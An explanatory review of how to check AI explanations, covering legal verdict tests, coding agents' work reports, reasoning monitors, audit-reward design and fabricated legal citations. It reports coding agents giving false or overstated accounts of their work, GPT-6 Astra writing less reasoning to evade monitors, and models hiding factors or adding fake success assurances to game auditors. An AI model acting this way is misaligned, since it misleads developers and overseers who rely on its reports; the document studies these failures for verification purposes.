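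*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The partner's opinion might lead the model to look harder for arguments in favour of the clause, and those arguments, all written out, might then determine the answer. The explanation would give real causes of the answer but omit the partner's opinion. That may be good enough for a client who wants to know whether the clause is enforceable, but not for an applicant whose lawyer is looking for an improper influence on a decision, because that influence could be the part left out.

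### Swapping the legal authority

Lawyers tend to look first at the authority an argument relies on, such as a statute, treaty article, precedent or contract clause. Sadhu and colleagues tested whether a model's verdicts depend on the authority it cites. They kept the facts of a case the same, replaced the authority with an unrelated one and checked whether the verdict changed.

Their example is the case of the detainee whose medical letters prison staff read without consent. The model first has to decide whether the facts violate Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. It then gets the same facts with a question about Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the articles should find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3. If it finds a violation both times, it may be reacting to the staff's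 bad behavior rather than applying the article in question.

The researchers tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 8 billion to 70 billion weights. They instructed the models to name the authority they relied on. They used 30 cases for each model and each pair of authorities, but did not run every test on every model.

| Dataset | The model's task | What the researchers replaced | Cases in which the verdict changed |
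|---|---|---|---|
| ECHR | Decide whether facts violate an article of the Convention | Article 8, with Article 3 | 31.0–58.6% |
| SCOTUS | Decide whether a US Supreme Court opinion falls in a given area of law | Criminal procedure, with economic activity | 30.0–76.7% |
| ContractNLI | Decide whether a non-disclosure agreement contains a given obligation | Notice of compelled disclosure, with non-solicitation | 43.3–50.0% |
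| CaseHOLD | Choose which of five holdings fits an excerpt from a US decision | The name of the cited precedent, with "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0–21.7% |

The models named the correct authority in 66.7 to 100 per cent of their answers. All of them, including the largest model and one trained specifically for legal reasoning, named an authority more often than their answers depended on it. A second pair of authorities for ECHR and for SCOTUS gave similar results.

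The naming rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the question usually contained the authority and most models repeated it in their opening sentence. This experiment did not test citations that the model supplied itself, which a lawyer is more likely to see.

The rates of change are also easy to misread, because a perfect model would not change its verdict in 100 per cent of cases. In the samples for the first three datasets, the right answer was yes in 15 cases and no in 15. If the right answer about the replacement were always no, a perfect model would change its verdict in half of the cases. In the contract data, the right answer changed for only 12 of the 30 documents, so a perfect model would have changed its verdict 40 per cent of the time. All the models changed theirs more often than that, so some of the changes were mistakes.

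To address this, Sadhu and colleagues also tested cases in which the two authorities lead to different correct answers. A model that is always right would change its verdict in all of these cases. The tested models changed theirs in 21.4 to 53.3 per cent of ECHR cases, 33.3 to 66.7 per cent of SCOTUS cases and 50.0 to 66.7 per cent of contracts. These figures are better evidence than those in the table.

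Even so, a model can fail this stricter test by applying the right article badly. A rough calculation helps to separate the two explanations. Suppose a model answers a fraction *a* of questions correctly and its errors on the two authorities are independent. Its verdict changes when it gets both right or both wrong, which happens with probability

*a*² + (1 − *a*)².

A model that is right 80 per cent of the time would therefore change its verdict in 68 per cent of these cases, even if it never ignored the authority. The next table applies the formula to each model's accuracy in the original samples.

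| Model | ECHR, expected | ECHR, observed | Contracts, expected | Contracts, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80% | 48% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72% | 52% | 61% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 53% | 51% | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50% | 21% | 61% | 64% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 56% | 43% | 64% | 67% |

On contracts, ordinary mistakes could account for nearly all the unchanged verdicts. Every model on ECHR and all five on SCOTUS changed their verdicts less often than their accuracy would predict. The calculation assumes equal accuracy on both authorities, and the contract subset has only 10 to 12 usable cases per model. Still, it suggests that in the court cases the models relied too little on the authority, and that the contract results are much weaker evidence of this.

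Some verdicts change whenever the wording changes. To measure this, Sadhu and colleagues reworded the ECHR question without changing its meaning. Between 13.8 and 23.3 per cent of verdicts changed, depending on the model, compared with 31.0 to 58.6 per cent after the swap. The swap changed more verdicts than rewording did in every model, but some of those changes were probably due to the same instability.

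Sadhu and colleagues also tried a made-up authority. On ECHR, it changed both Qwen models' verdicts more often than Article 3 did (43.3 versus 33.3 per cent for the smaller model). They take this as a sign that something other than the authority may be changing the verdicts. The changes could also be sensible, since a careful lawyer would find no violation of an article that does not exist.

Replacing Article 8 with Article 3 causes part of the difficulty because it changes the question as well as the authority. CaseHOLD avoids this because only the precedent's name changes, while the excerpt and the five possible holdings stay the same. But the excerpt often contains enough to identify the right holding, so the name may be redundant. A human expert might also choose the same holding with the name blacked out. CaseHOLD's low rates therefore don't show that the models ignored the precedent.

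With 30 cases per cell, the margins of error are wide. Qwen3-14B changed 31.0 per cent of its ECHR verdicts, with a 95 per cent interval from 13.8 to 48.3. Most differences between individual models could be due to chance, so this ranking is not a sound basis for choosing a legal assistant.

The models in the study are much less capable than the best commercial ones, which may do better. A law firm could test this with its own assistant, because comparing answers does not require access to a model's weights. It could give the assistant the same facts with a different legal authority, one that plainly leads to a different answer. It could also ask the original question in several wordings to see how much the answer varies when only the wording changes. If the answer stays the same when the authority changes, the firm has good reason to check the legal analysis from the beginning.

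### What coding agents report about their work

A coding agent usually finishes with a message about what it changed and whether the tests pass. Developers can check this message more easily than a lawyer can check a verdict, because the software around the agent, rather than the agent itself, logs every file the agent opens and every command it runs.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with logs of their actions in 5,851 sessions from a public collection of real development work. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical message contained four claims. On average, a message referred to about one action in eleven. A summary has to leave most actions out, so these omissions alone are not a fault. More seriously, some messages included claims of results when the agent had not taken the action that would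 have produced them. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had searched the test files but never run them.

The more an agent had departed from its announced plan, the more its message resembled the plan instead of the log. The message therefore helps developers least when the work has gone differently from what they expected.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked individual claims in a random sample of 435 reports from the same collection against the conversation and log preceding each report. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37 per cent), and three or more in 57.

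In one session, a program failed because its database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them and wrote that this ensured the tables would exist. After a restart, the user saw the same errors. The routine was discarding every database command because each began with a comment. The agent had added the calls, but its explanation, like the note on the patch for account 123, presented an edit as a repair without establishing that the edit addressed the cause.

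Yang and colleagues classified such errors using 339 other claims, each of which an agent had admitted was wrong or unsupported after a user challenged it. A claim can fall into more than one category.

| Error | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the change to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do files when there were 10 |
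| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent program without isolating it from the others |
| Work credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | The agent called a new release healthy on the strength of a check on the old one |

These shares cover only the mistakes that users noticed. An unsupported explanation of a cause is harder to spot than a recurring error message, so faulty technical explanations may be more common than the table shows. Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 more user messages and a median of about five and a half minutes of the agent's time.

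Other experiments had more favourable results. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), two widely used agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent configurations small programs, each with a shortcut that only looked like a solution. In 12 attempts, most configurations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. In *VISTA* (2026), where agents built web applications from designs, the agent claimed that a failed check had passed in 8.3 per cent of runs.

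The results differ partly because the studies counted different things. An agent can run every test and report the results correctly but still be wrong that the job is complete, as the agent with 225 passing tests was. An agent can also test one version and deliver another. In *AgentSWE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program handled both development cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. "I ran the tests" is therefore much easier to verify than "the problem is fixed", and developers should know what the tests cover before treating the first claim as support for the second.

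Newer models may report more honestly. OpenAI chose coding tasks likely to elicit misleading reports and tested whether models made false claims about completed work, tool access and checks. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Yang and colleagues cite *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, for the finding that inaccurate reports make up a growing share of problems between developers and agents. That share could grow even if newer models report more honestly, because other problems may have become rarer. The analysis also counts only problems that developers objected to, so it misses false reports that they believed.

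A second model can compare a report with the log, but its verdicts need checking too. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim, then judged 99 claims by hand. The model accepted 67 per cent of those claims and the human coder accepted 36 per cent, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. Yang and colleagues got much better results by giving GPT-6 Astra a list of the typical errors and requiring it to cite evidence for each claim. It caught 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 per cent of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. The same model caught 60 per cent when it was given only a general request to look for unfaithful claims.

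Comparing an agent's report with the log shows what the agent did, but usually not why. If the agent writes that it chose one repair over another because the chosen repair was safer, the logged commands cannot confirm that this was the reason.

### Watching the reasoning for misconduct

AI companies also read written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI monitors the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra whenever the model uses tools. The model's system card reports that monitorability, OpenAI's term for how well a monitor can detect misconduct, is substantially lower than in earlier models. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information and has more control over what its reasoning contains. In one test, Astra wrote less reasoning when told that a monitor would read it, and it sometimes escaped detection.

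Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitors, so it shows what the model can do more than what it normally does. OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The model could evade monitors mainly on tasks it can do without writing anything down, but the number of such tasks is growing. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the reasoning. Finding nothing suspicious in a model's reasoning is weaker evidence than it was a year earlier.

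### Rewarding faithful explanations

Training a model to write better explanations is risky because the model may learn only to make them look honest. Jacovi and Goldberg's system with a separate component for justifications had this flaw. Yang and colleagues mention a newer example, in which a model trained to simulate an agent's environment learned to add assurances of success to its output. The judging model gave this model higher scores, although its predictions were no more accurate. Partly for such reasons, developers are wary of rewarding the reasoning itself. Anthropic said in its report on Claude Opus 4.5 that it refrains from training on the model's chain of thought, and OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant direct pressure of this kind affected Astra.

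Training a model for better legal reasoning does not necessarily make its explanations more faithful either. Sadhu and colleagues compared Legal-Δ-14B, which its developers trained on legal reasoning by rewarding good results, with a counterpart that lacked this training. On ECHR, Legal-Δ-14B was right in 83.3 per cent of cases and the counterpart in 73.3 per cent. Legal-Δ-14B's verdict changed with the authority in 33.3 per cent of cases, compared with 26.7 per cent for the counterpart, a difference of only two cases out of 30. The comparison is approximate because the researchers had to reconstruct Legal-Δ-14B from partial files.

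A safer approach is to reward explanations that hold up when tested by experiment. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model rates how much each factor in its input influences its answer, from 0 to 1. An auditor then replaces the factor several times. The true influence Δ is the probability that a replacement changes the answer.

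In one example, a model predicts which of two candidates a manager will hire. One is a punctual White man with three years of experience, and the other is a Black woman with five years of experience who arrives five minutes late. The model predicts that the man will be hired and reports an influence of 0.1 for identity and 0.9 for the job's requirements. Changing "White man" to "Asian woman" leaves the prediction the same, so identity should have scored 0 in this test. Removing the punctuality requirement reverses the prediction, so the requirements should have scored 1.

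The penalty for each factor is (*p* − *D*)², where *p* is the model's number and *D* is the share of replacements that changed the answer. If the auditor checks every factor, the model's average penalty is lowest when it reports the true influence. But each check costs money, and an auditor with a small budget will be tempted to check only the factors that the model calls important. The model could then avoid penalties by leaving those factors out.

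Suppose a factor's true influence is 0.5 and the auditor makes three replacements. *D* can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, so even a truthful report of 0.5 incurs an average penalty of 0.083. A false report of 0 would incur an average penalty of 0.333 if the auditor checked it. But if the auditor checks factors in proportion to their reported importance, they never check a factor reported as 0, so the false report incurs no penalty. If the auditor chooses factors at random, they are as likely to check a false report as a truthful one, so the truthful report has the lower average penalty.

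Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that always chose the report with the lowest expected penalty. When an auditor checked factors in proportion to their reported importance, the agent hid 36.9 per cent of the factors. A bonus for each reported factor made it exaggerate irrelevant ones instead. When the auditor kept the total number of checks the same but spread 10 per cent of them evenly over all factors, about 98 per cent of reports were truthful.

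When Zhang and colleagues showed five commercial language models the expected reward for each possible report, the models hid factors under one rule and told the truth under the other. The rule affected their reports much less when they had only a description of it. The researchers did not train any of these models, so it is still unknown whether rewards of this kind would produce a model that explains itself faithfully. Their checks also replace one factor at a time, so they would miss both factors when either alone is enough for a refusal.

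The advice for auditors is useful even without any training. An auditor who tests only the reasons in a model's explanation can find false reasons but not missing ones. Some checks should therefore cover factors that the explanation does not mention, especially sensitive ones such as sex or ethnicity.

### What written reasoning is good for

Written reasoning is still useful as a source of leads, such as a treaty article for a lawyer to look up or a diagnosis for a developer to test. The claim that one audio component caused the silence was worth testing, for instance by replacing only that component, but the agent was wrong to report it as a finding. Because a good lead saves a search, explanations that are often unfaithful can be worth reading if they take little time to check.

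Written reasoning can also reveal errors that a bare answer would hide. If a model's analysis assumes a notice period of 30 days and the contract provides for 60, the lawyer knows that the argument fails as written, even if she doesn't know whether the model relied on the wrong number.

Sometimes the text reveals something that nobody thought to look for. OpenAI read GPT-6 Astra's reasoning on 54,218 simulated coding tasks and flagged 34 cases of serious misconduct. If a loan model's reasoning mentioned an applicant's ethnicity, her lawyer would have a strong reason to demand a test in which only the ethnicity changes. The applicant would need the same test if the reasoning did not mention her ethnicity, but it would be harder to persuade a court to order one.

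## Citations to legal sources

The citations are usually the easiest part of a model's legal analysis to check, because a reviewer needs access only to the cited decision, not to the model.

The citation *Mohawk Industries, Inc. v. Carpenter*, 130 S. Ct. 599, 608–09 (2009) gives the parties' names, volume 130 of the Supreme Court Reporter, the page where the decision starts, the pages with the relevant passage, and the year. A reviewer can ask five questions about it, each corresponding to a kind of error in the classification that *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) bases on real court filings.

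| Question | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the decision exist? | Non-existent citation | A plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no case |
| Does the name match the reference? | Case name mismatch | A lawyer cited a case called *Tinch* under the database number of *Dolberry v. Jakob* |
| Is the page right? | Incorrect page | "830 F.3d at 514" becomes "830 F.3d at 511" |
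| Is the quotation exact? | Misquotation | A filing quoted a sentence from *Chambers v. NASCO* that is not in the decision |
| Does the decision support the claim? | Misrepresentation | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* on a point of defamation law that the decision does not discuss |

The questions get harder in roughly this order. The first two need only a lookup, the next two require reading the decision, and the last requires legal judgement.

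### One citation, five checks

A brief in *McCarthy v. Fuller* argued that allowing an immediate appeal would not "swallow the final judgment rule" or impose significant "institutional costs", and cited *Mohawk* at pages 608–09. The final judgment rule generally makes parties wait until a case is over to appeal. Liu and colleagues had an agent running GPT-5 check the citation.

1. **Existence.** The agent searched CourtListener, a free database of American court decisions, for page 608 and found nothing. It then tried page 599, where the decision starts, and found it.
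2. **Name.** The decision at that reference was *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, as the brief said.
3. **Page.** CourtListener's copy had no page numbers from the Supreme Court Reporter. At step 28 a web search turned up documents with page references, but the agent still left the page unconfirmed.
4. **Quotation.** The agent marked both phrases as correct. However, its search results included a concurring opinion in which the quotation marks close after "swallow", so "the final judgment rule" is the concurring justice's own wording. That opinion refers to page 605 of the Court's opinion for the quoted words, not to 608. The brief may therefore have quoted the concurrence, which has less authority than the Court's opinion.
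5. **Support.** In *Mohawk* the Court refused to allow immediate appeals against orders to disclose communications between lawyers and clients. The decision shows that the Court worries about too many early appeals. It does not show that an early appeal in *McCarthy* would be harmless, which the brief had to argue for itself.

A lawyer with a paid database could have checked the page number in a minute. The fifth check would have taken her longer, because she would have had to work out what the brief took from *Mohawk* and what it added.

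Even looking up a cited case in a legal database can mislead. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first prominent American case about citations invented by AI, a judge attached one of the fake decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to the order punishing the lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases, initially imported the full text of the fake decision, with links to other fake cases it cited. Within a few days, both companies replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers. They now put warnings on decisions that discuss suspected fake citations.

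### How often models invent cases

Liu and colleagues tested eight generations of the model behind free ChatGPT on 92 drafting prompts reconstructed from filings with false citations. They checked more than 8,000 citations and counted one as false only if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference. The overall rate of citation errors could therefore be higher than the rates they report.

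About 25 per cent of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23 per cent for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one false citation in a brief with 20 citations would be about 22 per cent at the GPT-4o rate and about 74 per cent at the GPT-5.1 rate. The experiment does not cover the models of late 2026.

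Newer models also cited more cases per document, and those cases were less well known. Other courts had cited the typical case chosen by GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, compared with a median of 105 times for the cases chosen by one GPT-4o model. A lesser-known precedent may suit the client's facts better, but a reviewer is less likely to recognise it and may have more trouble finding it.

Liu and colleagues identified over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, partly from a worldwide database that the researcher Damien Charlotin maintains. The database listed about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The legal software vendor Vaquill (2026) reports that it listed 2,184 by October 2026. These totals can rise even if models improve, because more people use the models and judges have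 learned to look for false citations. The totals also leave out false citations that nobody noticed.

Specialist legal software does not remove the problem. Charlotin's entries include fabricated cases in filings that lawyers prepared with CoCounsel and with Lexis's Protégé. The mistakes also occur in decisions, as well as in parties' filings. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist.

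### Automatic citation checking

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,300 short texts to find out whether AI could do the checking. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs that lawyers had filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and inserted errors into half of them. The other 300 texts were language models' statements of what a case had decided. The AI agent could search CourtListener and the web, open decisions and keep notes on what it had confirmed, for up to 30 steps per excerpt.

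Three measures describe the results:

- Recall is the share of the errors that the agent found.
- Precision is the share of its warnings that were right.
- F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low.

GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4 per cent, a precision of 40.8 per cent and an F1 of 55.0 per cent, so about 59 per cent of its warnings were false. Without search, its recall was 58.2 per cent. The published scores are consistent with pooling the warnings from all excerpts rather than averaging a score for each. The breakdown by error type implies that GPT-5 found about 265 of the 314 errors in the 390 test excerpts and gave about 385 false warnings, or roughly one per excerpt.

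The share of warnings that are false would be higher in ordinary use, because a careful lawyer's brief typically contains far fewer errors than the benchmark. If errors were a tenth as common and the number of false warnings stayed the same, about 94 per cent of the warnings would be false.

A later system, Claude Code running Opus 4.8, raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors. Its precision was 76.1 per cent, so about 24 per cent of its warnings were false. Its recall was 62.8 per cent and its F1 was 68.8 per cent. The two systems differed most on page numbers.

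| Error | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100.0% | 93.5% |
| Case name mismatch | 100.0% | 83.8% |
| Incorrect page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresentation | 83.2% | 66.4% |

A lawyer about to sign a brief might prefer GPT-5's results despite the false warnings, since one missed error could lead to a sanction. A court clerk who screens hundreds of filings might prefer Claude Code's. Both still need the fifth check, because GPT-5 missed about one misrepresentation in six and Claude Code missed one in three.

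Many false warnings came from gaps in the free database CourtListener. The test set had 132 correct citations that were missing from it. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66 per cent of them as errors, GPT-5 flagged 25 per cent and Claude Code about 11 per cent. The better agents looked for other evidence, such as a later decision citing the same case. GPT-5 also correctly flagged more than ten mistakes that the human authors had made in the original briefs, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*.

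Models do better at the fifth check when they don't have to find the decision themselves. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of a decision by New York's highest court and a short claim about it. The models had to classify the claim as supported by the decision, contradicted by it or neither. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, classified 97 per cent of 3,396 claims correctly. It may have had an advantage, because the same model apparently helped to write the claims.

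Together, the seven models accepted as supported 4.3 per cent of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4 per cent of the claims that it did not address. Reviewers should therefore be especially careful with plausible additions. In one example, a claim described a conviction for leaving the scene of a personal injury accident, while the decision gave only the number of the statute. Most models accepted the claim, probably because they relied on information about the statute from outside the decision. Demir and Canbaz count this as an error, although many lawyers would accept the description after looking up the statute. Models also had trouble with claims that attributed a dissenting judge's view to the majority, or the reverse, an error similar to the possible mix-up over *Mohawk*.

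### Checking each claim before the answer goes out

A developer can build checks into the system that writes a brief instead of checking the finished brief. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two parts, a Drafter and a Critic, which are separate runs of the same language model.

The Drafter receives a legal question and eight passages that a search program selected from a fixed collection. It writes a conclusion, the legal rule, an explanation, an application to the facts, and the conclusion again. It must end every claim in the explanation and application with a passage's identifier. The Critic receives the question, the passages and the draft, but not the Drafter's reasoning. It splits the draft into claims and labels each supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited.

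A simple program decides whether the answer goes out by checking that all five parts are present and that the citations point to passages the Drafter received. The Critic's labels do not affect this decision, but the system attaches them to the drafts it releases. If a draft fails, the Drafter can try again, and after three failed rounds the system marks the answer as not passed. In 925 runs, 912 drafts passed in the first round and 13 never passed.

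An unsupported claim can therefore reach the reader, but with a warning. In one example, the Drafter wrote that a marketing agreement did not address ownership of intellectual property, and cited a clause about sharing revenue. The Critic marked the claim unsupported, and the system released the answer anyway. The claim might have been true, but no single clause can show that a contract omits something, so a lawyer would have to read the whole agreement to check the claim.

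On 185 legal questions, GANDR reached 70.8 per cent strict accuracy, compared with 59.5 per cent for the best of five alternatives using the same model. An answer counted as correct if its conclusion was right and every citation pointed to a passage the system had retrieved. This measure does not test whether the passage supports the claim. The Critic almost never changed an answer, so it cannot have caused the gain. Qian and colleagues attribute the lead to the Drafter's instructions and the rule for releasing drafts. With the stronger model GPT-5.4, the lead shrank to 3.2 percentage points.

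The Critic's labels help the lawyer decide which claims to read first. Two law-trained annotators labelled 148 claims without seeing the Critic's verdicts. Where the annotators agreed with each other, the Critic flagged 88 per cent of the claims they considered inadequately supported, and 80 per cent of its flags were right. It often chose a different label from theirs, so a lawyer should treat both "miscited" and "unsupported" as reasons to check the claim.

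GANDR works only with the sources it receives. If the collection lacks the leading precedent, or includes a precedent that a higher court has since overruled, the advice can be wrong even if every claim passes. The Critic also checks whether a source supports a claim by reading the text, unlike systems that turn a statute into code and compute the result.

### The duty to verify, and its cost

Lawyers remain responsible for citations that an AI wrote. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, advises that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, but that lawyers must review all AI output, including citations, and correct any errors before submitting it to a court. The opinion is advisory, but courts have binding rules. UNC Law Library reports that Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules in May 2026 so that filings must include verification that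 the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate.

Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes what can happen to a lawyer who does not check citations. A Cleveland lawyer's brief against the city cited four cases that did not exist and quoted words that were not in the decisions she cited. When the federal court asked for copies of the four cases, she sent 1,395 pages of other decisions. The court also found that she had misrepresented seven real cases and ordered her to pay $7,500. Ohio's Supreme Court suspended her indefinitely in November 2026 for this and other misconduct.

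A lawyer who merely passes on a colleague's brief has the same duty. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over AI-generated authorities, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. One of them, who had received the brief at the last minute, accepted responsibility and avoided the $3,000 sanctions that the judge imposed on the other two.

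In the Ohio case, the city's lawyers found the false citations, and the court then searched for the cases itself. Opponents sometimes recover the cost of checking citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. But the judge noted that the lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

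Checking citations is hardest for people without a lawyer, who account for about 60 per cent of the American cases in Charlotin's database. Liu and colleagues note that commercial databases can charge up to $100 per search. CourtListener is free but incomplete, and does not show whether a precedent is still good law. About a fifth of the decisions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which helps explain the poor results on pages. In Canada, where a free public database covers all courts, a tribunal could reasonably say that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search".

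Automatic checking also takes a lot of computation. GPT-5 used an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, or between four and five per citation. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has over 1,000 citations, so checking it at that rate would take more than 4,000 steps.

### Support is not reliance

A correct citation shows that a source supports the claim, but not that the model used that source. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a small model who played the Joker in a Batman film. It answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of the answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article was still available.

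The citation moved to the altered passage for 9 to 15 per cent of claims in three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3 per cent in a fourth set based on web pages. Three versions of the model with further training that rewarded correct answers did no better overall. Larger models may cite more faithfully, but a reader could not tell this from the citation alone.

*ProvenAI* (2026) applies the but-for test to sources by removing one and checking whether the answer or its citations change. An unchanged answer is ambiguous, because it may have come from the model's training or from another passage. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs alone cannot show whether a model relied on a source, and examines the model's internal computations instead.

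Whether a model relied on the source it cites matters more in a decision about a person than in a legal brief. Suppose a benefits agency's model refuses a claim and cites a regulation. If the decision did not depend on the regulation, as in many of the cases that Sadhu and colleagues tested, the claimant's lawyer could prove that the regulation does not apply and still not know why the model refused.

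## Explanations that can be executed or proved

A computer can check an explanation written as code or logic, which makes it much easier to verify than prose. A developer can run a description of a fault against the program, and an auditor can run a regulation against the facts of a case. However, the computer checks only what the author wrote, which may differ from what the bug report or the statute meant.

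### Testing a property

An ordinary test gives a program one input and compares the result with one expected output. For the bank's `balance` function, it might check that deposits of 45.67, 45.67 and 100 add up to 191.34. A property-based test states a rule that should hold for every input of a certain kind, and a software library generates inputs to try to break it. This one uses Hypothesis, a library for Python:

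```python
@given(lists(integers(min_value=1, max_value=500)))
def test_balance(deposits):
    assert balance(deposits) == sum(deposits)
```

The first line makes Hypothesis generate lists of whole numbers from 1 to 500, which stand for amounts in cents. The last line is the property. When Hypothesis generates a list with a repeated amount, the test fails and the developer sees the list. The test would still fail after the patch for account 123, because that patch doesn't change the function itself.

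Programmers state such properties more formally as a Hoare triple, {*P*} *C* {*Q*}. It means that if the condition *P* holds before the program *C* runs, and *C* finishes, then *Q* holds afterwards. A correct `balance` function would satisfy

{*deposits* is any list of amounts} *b* = balance(*deposits*) {*b* is the sum of *deposits*}.

To explain the fault, a developer needs a triple that is true of the faulty program. She might try

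{some amount appears more than once} *b* = balance(*deposits*) {*b* is not the sum of *deposits*}.

This is nearly right, but an account with two deposits of 45.67 and two reversals has repeated amounts and a correct balance, because the errors cancel out. The triple becomes true if she adds "and every amount is positive" to the first condition. A property-based test can show that the original version was too broad, but it can't prove the corrected one, because it checks only some of the possible lists.

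### From a bug report to three conditions

Kang and colleagues' tool AutoCodeSherpa takes a bug report and the faulty program and produces executable conditions that match the stages by which a fault becomes a failure. The input condition describes the inputs that trigger the fault, the infection condition describes the wrong internal state at a particular line, and the output condition describes the visible symptom. The input and output conditions form a property-based test, and the tool evaluates the infection condition while the program runs.

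One of their examples comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had defined *f* to square a number and *g* to double it, and asked for the numerical value of *f*(*g*(2)). The answer should have been 16, but SymPy returned the expression *f*(*g*(2)) unevaluated. AutoCodeSherpa explained the fault in five steps:

1. **Generalise the report.** A language model listed several inputs that should trigger the fault, with the expected and actual results. It added *g*(*f*(2)), which should give 8.
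2. **Write a test.** The model wrote a property-based test that tries *f*(*g*(*x*)) for a range of whole numbers and detects an unevaluated expression. The tool ran the test to confirm that at least one input triggered the failure.
3. **Refine the test.** The tool looks for inputs that fail for an unrelated reason and inputs that do not fail at all. If it finds any, the model revises the conditions, much as the developer did by adding "every amount is positive".
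4. **Find the code.** A second agent searched SymPy for suspicious functions. This was easy because the report already named the right one.
5. **Describe the wrong state.** A third agent chose lines that every triggering input reaches and wrote a condition for each. The tool rejects a condition that is false for a triggering input or true during an unrelated test, and gives the agent up to five attempts to correct it.

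The resulting infection condition was that a function's argument is itself a function. SymPy had *g*(2) where it needed the number 4, so it could not convert the result to a decimal and ran an error handler that should not have run. A developer can therefore predict that other nested functions will fail too.

### How often the conditions are right

Kang and colleagues tested AutoCodeSherpa on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. They mainly used GPT-5-mini, a small model by the standards of late 2026.

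| Condition | Number generated | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 433, one per issue | 85.7% |
| Output | 433, one per issue | 79.0% |
| Infection | 1,001, covering 289 issues | 79.7% |

Both halves of the test were correct for 318 of the 500 issues (64 per cent). Much of this accuracy came from running the tests and revising them. Only 246 of the model's 477 first attempts were correct. This process corrected 83 tests and discarded 44, of which 35 were wrong.

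The tests can also help a developer decide whether to accept a patch. Kang and colleagues ran them on 396 patches by the coding agent SpecRover, 245 of which were incorrect. AutoCodeSherpa's tests rejected 105 of the incorrect patches. Tests by the coding agent OpenHands, the best alternative, rejected 47, and SpecRover's own tests rejected 29.

AutoCodeSherpa still passed 140 incorrect patches and rejected 19 of the 151 correct ones. Of the patches that passed, 49 per cent were correct, compared with 38 per cent of all patches. A failed test is therefore a good reason to look for a mistake, but passing is weak evidence that a patch is correct.

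Of the 140 missed patches, 53 were missed because the test checked only whether the program raised an error. Any patch that suppressed the error passed, even if the program then returned the wrong answer. In another 51 cases, the bug report did not fully describe the correct behaviour, so nobody could have written a complete test from it. In the other 36, the developers' own fix went beyond the bug report, and Kang and colleagues had counted patches as incorrect if they did not do the same.

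The conditions can also point to the wrong place. One report concerned a function called `urlize` in Django, a framework for building websites. Django has two functions with that name, and one just calls the other. AutoCodeSherpa described the calling function, but the fault was in the function it called. Its conditions captured something that accompanied the failure but did not cause it.

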